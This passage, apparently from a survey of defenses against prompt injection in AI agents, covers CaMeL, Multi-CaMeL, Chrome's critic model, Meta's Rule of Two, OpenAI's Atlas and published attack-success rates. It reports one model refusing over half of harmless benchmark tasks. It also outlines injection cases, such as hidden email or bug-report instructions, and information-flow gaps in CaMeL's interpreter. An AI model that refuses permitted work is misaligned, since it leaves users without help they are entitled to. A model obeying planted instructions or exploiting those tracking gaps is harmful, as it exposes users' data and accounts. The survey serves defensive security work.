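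Each agent had treated the text it received exactly as CaMeL requires, but the text counted as trusted once it passed from one agent to another. The researchers also proved that if agents can freely pass results to each other and at least one tool returns untrusted data, some user request will let that data affect another agent's plan.

Multi-CaMeL applies Willison's separation to the messages between agents. Each message has separate parts for instructions and data, and the receiving agent's privileged model gets only the instructions. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. As long as the interpreter tracks the data correctly, outside text can't add a step to any agent's program.

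The team divided AgentDojo's tools among several agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models. In each cell below, the first number is for agents without CaMeL, the second for agents that each run CaMeL separately, and the third for Multi-CaMeL. The team measured utility without attacks.

| Model | Attack success | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% → 0.0% → 0.0% | 86.6% → 73.2% → 66.0% |
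| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% → 0.0% → 0.0% | 69.1% → 53.6% → 52.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% → 0.5% → 0.0% | 78.4% → 38.1% → 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% → 0.4% → 0.0% | 76.3% → 42.3% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% → 0.0% → 0.0% | 27.8% → 13.4% → 7.2% |

The average attack success rate fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with separate CaMeL agents and 0.0% with Multi-CaMeL. The last improvement is tiny because the static attacks seldom exploited the gap between agents. The demonstration and the proof are better arguments for Multi-CaMeL because they show that the gap exists even if a benchmark's attacks don't exploit it.

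Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the additional drop in completed tasks under Multi-CaMeL as generally modest. That is fair for Claude Fable 5, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each lost more than a third of the tasks they could still do with separate CaMeL agents. GPT-5.5's task completion rate fell by about 21 percentage points in all, even though no attacks had succeeded against it without the defense. The researchers warn that this perfect security score may reflect weak attacks.

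Fable 5 also refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the other 45, its utility fell only from 91.1% to 84.4%. On a second benchmark, about industrial equipment, GPT-5.5's score fell from 87.5% to 79.5% with Multi-CaMeL. Better models seem to handle these restrictions better, though not consistently. All of these tests had CaMeL's security policies switched off, and Garby and colleagues' results suggest that switching them on could reduce performance much more.

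### Where a rule can't supply the answer

Any defense based on where data came from has difficulty when a user asks an agent to pay whatever an untrusted file says. If the rules forbid the payment, the agent can't do its job, and if they allow it, an attacker who can edit the file can choose who gets paid. The CaMeL team ran into the same case in its own tests and treated it as outside the scope of its design. Catching the attack requires judging whether the bill looks genuine, and a label showing where the file came from doesn't help with that.

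Misleading text, such as the false pressure report, raises the same difficulty. A person who acts on such a report can do the damage the agent wasn't allowed to do. Narisetty and colleagues expect this gap to grow as people rely on more text from agents.

Careful programming can prevent some side channels, but others are a limit of the design. Garby and colleagues found that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes fails to track secret or untrusted data. CaMeL updates a variable's label only if the program changes the variable, but leaving it unchanged can also reveal information. For example, if a program changes a setting only when an account balance is low, an unchanged setting reveals that the balance is high. They also found that inserting an untrusted value into a longer piece of text can make it count as trusted.

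CaMeL's programs also run inside a loop that retries after a failure. CaMeL doesn't track this loop, so repeated failures can gradually reveal a secret. Multi-CaMeL doesn't retry, but it shares CaMeL's problem with unchanged variables. CaMeL's guarantee therefore applies more fully to its design than to the software people can download.

Programmers can fix such errors. Garby and colleagues wrote their own interpreter in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and proved that it tracks data correctly. The proof does not cover what an observer can learn from whether a program finishes.

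The proof also assumes the original labels are correct, so it doesn't help when someone has tricked the user into pasting in an attacker's text, a weakness Willison pointed out in 2023. Narisetty and colleagues found that none of the systems they surveyed specified well enough how to assign labels. They expect real deployments to fail at the step where somebody has to decide which email header, passage of text or other agent to trust.

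All of these problems create pressure to ask the user for approval. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of bad requests and never gets tired. An attacker who can make 20 requests would still get at least one approved about 88% of the time, because the chance of catching all 20 is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%.

Aljumaily and colleagues simulated human reviewers whose performance starts at 90% and falls as requests pile up. When these reviewers were the only protection against a completely hijacked model, the attacker carried out a severe action, such as changing an industrial setting, in every run. Automatically refusing everything after the first request lowered that to 17% of runs. With the strictest checks in front of the reviewers, no severe action got through. The simulation depends on assumptions about how quickly people tire, and the team didn't test real reviewers.

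## What companies deploy and what vendors added besides classifiers

The large AI companies mostly sell agents that still read untrusted text and plan as they go. They add several partial defenses and ask the user to approve the riskiest actions. Some ideas from CaMeL and similar designs have reached their products, usually in a weaker form.

### Microsoft's layers

Microsoft assumes that some injections will succeed and tries to stop them from doing harm. It compares this approach to features in ordinary software that keep a programming error from turning into a break-in.

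Suppose a stranger's email contains an instruction for an assistant to forward the sales figures. The system prompt already includes guidance on handling outside text, spotlighting marks the email, and Prompt Shields scans it. If Prompt Shields flags the email, the application must block it or respond in another way, and the security team can review the alert with others from the same attack. All of these measures are probabilistic.

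If the model obeys the email anyway, ordinary software limits what it can do. Administrators can restrict which files Microsoft 365 Copilot uses and stop it from summarizing files with a confidential label. The software also blocks certain untrusted links and the image addresses that Rehberger reported. In Outlook, Copilot can draft a reply, but the user has to send it.

The file restrictions work only if somebody sets them up. A rule about confidential files won't protect sales figures that nobody has labelled confidential. Microsoft lists FIDES and the six design patterns as research toward its next generation of defenses, so Copilot may not yet have FIDES's guarantees.

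Microsoft has also added spotlighting to Prompt Shields as a public preview. The announcement repeats the headline result from 2024 without mentioning later adaptive attacks. It describes the feature as detecting and blocking malicious text, and the sample output lists a suspicious passage with a risk level and a reason, as a classifier would. The original method only marked the text, so the old test results may not be a good guide to how well the new feature works.

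### Chrome's isolated critic

Google's Chrome browser has the clearest link to the dual-LLM pattern. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, describes a second model called the User Alignment Critic and says that the dual-LLM pattern and CaMeL partly inspired it. Google Cloud also credits CaMeL in its material for corporate IT departments.

Chrome's main model reads web pages and decides what to click or type next. Google uses spotlighting and training on known attacks to make this model harder to fool, but accepts that it remains vulnerable. Before each action, the critic checks a description of the action against the user's goal. It never receives the unfiltered web page. If the user wants a T-shirt, the critic should approve adding one to the shopping cart, but it should veto opening the user's bank account and send back an explanation. After repeated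 vetoes, the agent can return control to the user.

CaMeL's planning model finishes its program before anything opens the outside text, while Chrome's planning model reads the text first and a second model, the critic, checks the result. Chrome's arrangement suits the web, where an agent often can't know which button to press until it has seen the page. But it lacks CaMeL's guarantee, because the critic is a language model and may approve a bad action. The critic might also have trouble catching the wrong address for Bob, since it can't read the notes the address came from.

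Chrome adds limits on which websites the agent can use. Browsers normally prevent one site from reading another's data, but an agent logged in to both could carry data between them. Google's design keeps two lists for each task, one of sites the agent may read and one of sites where it may also click and type. An agent shopping for a recipe could read the recipe site and fill a cart at a supermarket, but it couldn't open the user's email. A separate component that never sees web content decides which sites go on the lists. The first release had only the list of sites where the agent may also click and type, and Google said it would adjust the system after seeing how people used it.

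Some of Chrome's other checks are deterministic. The agent may open a model-written web address only if the address is a known public one, which makes it harder to hide private data in it. The agent also needs permission to visit sites on a fixed list, such as banks, and to sign in with a saved password, which the model never sees. For purchases and messages, Parker says only that the agent "will try to pause", so that protection seems to depend partly on a model detecting when to pause.

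Parker gives no attack success rates for any of this, but Google offers up to $20,000 to outsiders who show a serious breach of these boundaries.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

In June 2025, Willison published a test for developers, which he called the *lethal trifecta*. An agent is vulnerable to data theft if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate with the outside world. An email assistant usually meets all three conditions, and removing any one prevents this kind of theft. Developers can apply the test without knowing anything about the model.

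Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test, and says that it drew on both the lethal trifecta and a rule of the same name from Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
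- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person who approves its actions. The lethal trifecta covers only theft, while property C also covers damage, such as a deleted file or an unwanted payment.

Meta's main example is Email-Bot, an imaginary assistant that receives spam containing an instruction to send the inbox to an attacker. The developer could remove A by letting the bot read email only from trusted senders, remove B by running it in a test environment with no real data, or restrict C by letting it send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. Restricting C is the most practical option for a real inbox, and Outlook does roughly this by making the user send Copilot's drafts.

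An agent can also change its combination partway through a job. It might browse the web with no access to company systems, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gets access to them. An injected instruction could still be in the model's input, but the agent would have no way to send the company's data out.

Willison liked the rule a lot but soon objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", including A with C. He argued that an agent that reads untrusted text (A) and can change things (C) may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers any sensitive system, so an agent without B can only change things that don't matter. Meta then relabelled the pairs "lower risk". The rule holds under Ayzenberg's reading, but only if the developer knows in advance which systems matter.

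Meta acknowledges that a user may approve a warning without reading it and that the rule doesn't stop an injection from putting false information in the agent's answer. It also expects demand for background agents that can't keep stopping to ask a person, and is researching whether another AI could supervise them, which would make the supervision probabilistic. Meta's examples are all hypothetical, and it doesn't say which of its own products follow the rule.

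Even so, Willison called the rule the best practical advice available, given that all twelve defenses in the October 2025 tests had failed. One reason is that a developer can check an agent against the rule in an afternoon, while adopting CaMeL means rebuilding the agent.

### OpenAI's browser and its advice to companies

OpenAI launched its Atlas browser in October 2025 with an agent that can operate web pages for the user. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem and described several protections. One is *logged-out mode*, in which the agent works without access to the user's accounts. This removes most of property B in the Rule of Two, and Willison, who reviewed the protections, thought it was very smart.

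He was less convinced by *watch mode*, which is supposed to pause the agent on sensitive sites when the user looks at something else. He tried it on GitHub and a banking site, and the agent kept going on both. Fortune (2025) later described watch mode as requiring the user to confirm sensitive actions like payments. OpenAI also advised people to give the agent narrow instructions, because a vague request makes it easier for hidden text to influence the agent. That fits AutoDojo's results, where attacks worked much more often on open-ended requests, but the advice makes the user responsible for part of the defense.

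OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained by trial and error to find exploits before criminals do. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, when a new kind of attack succeeds, OpenAI trains the agent against it and improves the monitoring around the agent. The attacks used in training therefore keep changing, as Nasr and colleagues had recommended. A company that runs the service centrally can also watch for new attacks across all its users, although this doesn't help the first victims.

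OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that by March 2026 the most effective real prompt injection attacks increasingly resembled *social engineering*, the tricks con artists use on people.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (August 2026), a guide for companies, relies much more on software outside the model. In one example, a developer asks a coding agent to fix a bug, and text in the code repository tells the agent to install unapproved software and turn off a security test. OpenAI calls instructions alone "a weak defense" in this case. It wants the repository's own rules to block both changes, and the agent to be allowed to propose a fix but not to add it to the finished product. This limits the harm to wasted time and harmful proposals.

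The guide's general rule is that untrusted content must not be able to authorize a sensitive action. This is close to the basic rule of the design patterns guide and very different from the 2023 course, made in partnership with OpenAI, that taught delimiters. But the rule is advice to customers, and those who ignore it get only the protections OpenAI has built in.

### Injection rates in 2026

Anthropic puts more emphasis on the model and publishes more numbers. It trains Claude to resist injections. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* reports that Anthropic's browser agent also has classifiers and ways to intervene when they detect something, and that human experts regularly attack the agent to test it. The article reports that an adaptive attacker succeeds 1% of the time and treats this as a meaningful risk.

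Claude's results have improved quickly. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded with one attempt and with repeated attempts in tests by Gray Swan, a security vendor. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the figures for the other two models come from TechFeed.

| Model | Benchmark | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
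|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) | older | 4.7% | 33.6% with 10, 63.0% with 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (2026) | newer | 0.5% | 5.5% with 15 |
| Claude Opus 5 (2026) | newer | 0.2% | 2.0% with 15 |

Repeated attempts matter because an attacker usually loses almost nothing when an injection fails. If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, at least one of ten would succeed 1 − 0.953<sup>10</sup> of the time, or about 38%, and at least one of a hundred would succeed 99% of the time. The measured rate was close to this estimate after ten attempts, at 33.6%, but far below it after a hundred, at 63.0%. Some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others, so extra attempts at those achieved little. A buyer who saw only the 4.7% figure would still badly underestimate how often a patient attacker succeeds.

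Attackers can also spread their attempts over many people. If an attacker sent one email to 10,000 assistants and each had a 0.2% chance of obeying it, about 20 would obey. That may be enough for an attacker who doesn't care who the victims are.

Results on the newer benchmark can't be compared directly with results on the older one. TechFeed reports that Anthropic developed the newer one with Gray Swan and two government institutes, Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), because Claude models had little room left to improve on the old one. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports a 0.1% attack success rate against that model after one attempt on the old benchmark and a rate still near zero after a hundred. The newer benchmark uses 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, other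 tools, and control of a computer screen. These attacks seem to be a fixed collection, so fifteen attempts drawn from it are a weaker test than fifteen by an attacker who learns from each failure.

Opus 5 did even better in the browser. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 scenarios. That is an excellent result, but it doesn't justify the headline. If the scenarios were a random sample of similar ones, a model that fails in about 2% of them would still have a one in twenty chance of passing all 129.

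In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 called the model behind both products its most robust to date on the newer benchmark. The tests included a safeguard that can pass a suspicious request to the older Opus 4.8 to answer. This is a reasonable way to test what customers use, but the scores don't measure the new model alone. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test. It also warned that Opus 5.5 was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

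New models don't always resist prompt injection better than older ones. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become worse at blocking injections. It criticized Anthropic for reporting this quietly under a reassuring headline, and found similar declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5. A company that upgrades its model therefore has to test its agent again. This includes Anthropic's customers, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced replacements for the September models on November 9.

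OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6, from August 2026, come from its own automated attacker, GPT-Red. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, direct attacks worked about 0.05% of the time on the Sol version. Indirect attacks, the kind that matters to an email assistant, worked 3.77% of the time on Sol, 3.32% on Terra and 2.94% on Luna. On Sol, they succeeded about 75 times as often as direct attacks. These percentages don't show that GPT-5.6 is easier to hijack than Claude, because the attackers and the tasks were different.

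Buyers have trouble comparing companies. A mid-2026 comparison in VentureBeat found that Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 in four kinds of work and reported how repeated attempts affected the results. OpenAI published a single score for GPT-5.5, covering known attacks on its connections to other services. Google published no injection benchmark for Gemini 3, and Meta reported AgentDojo results for its open models. Anthropic's numbers attract the most criticism, partly because it published more of them.

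### What vendors contributed

Several of these numbers depend on vendors. Gray Swan runs public contests in which people try to hijack agents, and Google DeepMind reused attacks from one of them in its late-2026 tests. Gray Swan's benchmarks also give Anthropic's customers a measurement that Anthropic didn't make alone, although Anthropic helped build the newer benchmark. VentureBeat lists Gray Swan and another vendor, Dreadnode, among the outside testers of the large laboratories' models.

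The same article reports that Promptfoo, which makes testing software, ran its own attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Jailbreaks succeeded 4.3% of the time at first but 78.5% of the time when the attacker could continue over several turns. Promptfoo published this weakness, while OpenAI's system card had no equivalent figure. Because the test measured jailbreaks, it provides little evidence about how the model handles instructions hidden in a stranger's email.

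Contests are especially useful because people can find attacks that a program misses, as they did in the October 2025 contest that HackAPrompt helped run. Lakera's Gandalf game has been less useful to other researchers than a contest with published results, because Lakera keeps much of its attack data private.

Vendors also found flaws in products, as Varonis did with Microsoft 365 Copilot. Other companies do this work too. Willison noted that Brave, a browser company, had reported leaks in other companies' browser agents the day before Stuckey described the protections in Atlas.

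Some vendors contributed through the researchers they employed. Researchers from Invariant Labs helped build AgentDojo and write the design patterns guide, and those from AI Sequrity Company helped break the twelve defenses. Without these researchers, the field would probably have had a weaker benchmark, though universities also helped pay for some of the work.

Vendors that sell testing, like Mindgard, have a commercial interest in seeing defenses fail, but attack results are fairly easy to check if the tester releases the attacks or gives them to the product's maker. A claim that a defense works is much harder to confirm.

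### Vendors that sell architecture

Some vendors now sell defenses that limit what a hijacked model can do. *The Archestra Dual LLM Pattern* (Iskhakov, 2025) describes a version of Willison's pattern that sits between a company's existing agent and its model. Iskhakov is chief technology officer of Archestra, which includes the pattern in its open-source platform.

Iskhakov compares the method to the children's game Guess Who?, in which players identify a hidden character by asking questions. In his example, a software bug report contains a hidden instruction that would make a coding agent publish its owner's passwords. The main agent never reads the report. It sends a quarantined model a multiple-choice question about what kind of request the report contains, with numbered answers. The quarantined model can reply only with a number, so the main agent receives the answer that the report requests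 a documentation change, but not the hidden instruction. After a few more questions, the main agent decides what to do.

Archestra's version applies Willison's 2023 exception for fixed categories repeatedly, until the agent has enough information. FIDES used the same idea five months earlier, but Archestra's version is easier to add to an existing agent. An attacker can still make the quarantined model choose wrong answers, and several in a row could lead the agent to pick a bad option from those it already had.

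Iskhakov admits that the method sometimes fails, in which case it asks the user to decide. He says this is rare but gives only one worked example and no success rates or utility figures. Archestra also applies the pattern automatically when a tool's output "looks suspicious", which has the same weakness as a classifier, because an attack that looks normal might never be quarantined. Developers can avoid this by specifying tools whose output is always quarantined, and they probably should for email.

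Other vendors sell permission checks. Oso, which makes access-control software, now promotes limits on agents' permissions and uses Meta's Rule of Two to explain the danger. LaunchSafe, whose staff tested Progent, is building products on the same kind of defense. These vendors are largely selling other people's ideas, but a company that would never build its own interpreter might buy one.

### The possibility of better unpublished work

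Published evidence probably undercounts what vendors do. A company that tests a bank's agent can't usually publish the results, and one that finds a strong attack may tell only the product's maker. A vendor with a good detector also has reasons to hide how it works from competitors and attackers. Academics and independent writers are rewarded for publishing, so a history based on public documents will tend to overrepresent them.

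The objection is strongest for attack research and testing. Private reports can lead to fixes that nobody traces back to a vendor, and a laboratory may reduce months of outside work to one percentage in its system card. Vendors may well have prevented more harm this way than their publications suggest.

This argument is weaker for defenses. Protect AI's first detector fell far short of its advertised accuracy in an outside test, and too few makers of closed tools gave Palit and Woods access. A vendor whose product withstood serious adaptive attacks would have a commercial reason to let outsiders confirm that. Secrecy also gave MELON little protection in the October 2025 tests.

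The large laboratories also keep some work private. Google hasn't published success rates for attacks on Chrome's layers of defense, and OpenAI uses its automated attacker mainly for its own products. Counting unpublished work could therefore raise the contribution of both groups, and outsiders can't tell which would gain more.

Unpublished work can protect a vendor's customers, but other people can't build on it. Preamble may have had a remedy in 2022, before Willison did, but its patent had no visible influence on CaMeL or FIDES. Willison published his untested idea in a blog post, and CaMeL and FIDES both improved on it.
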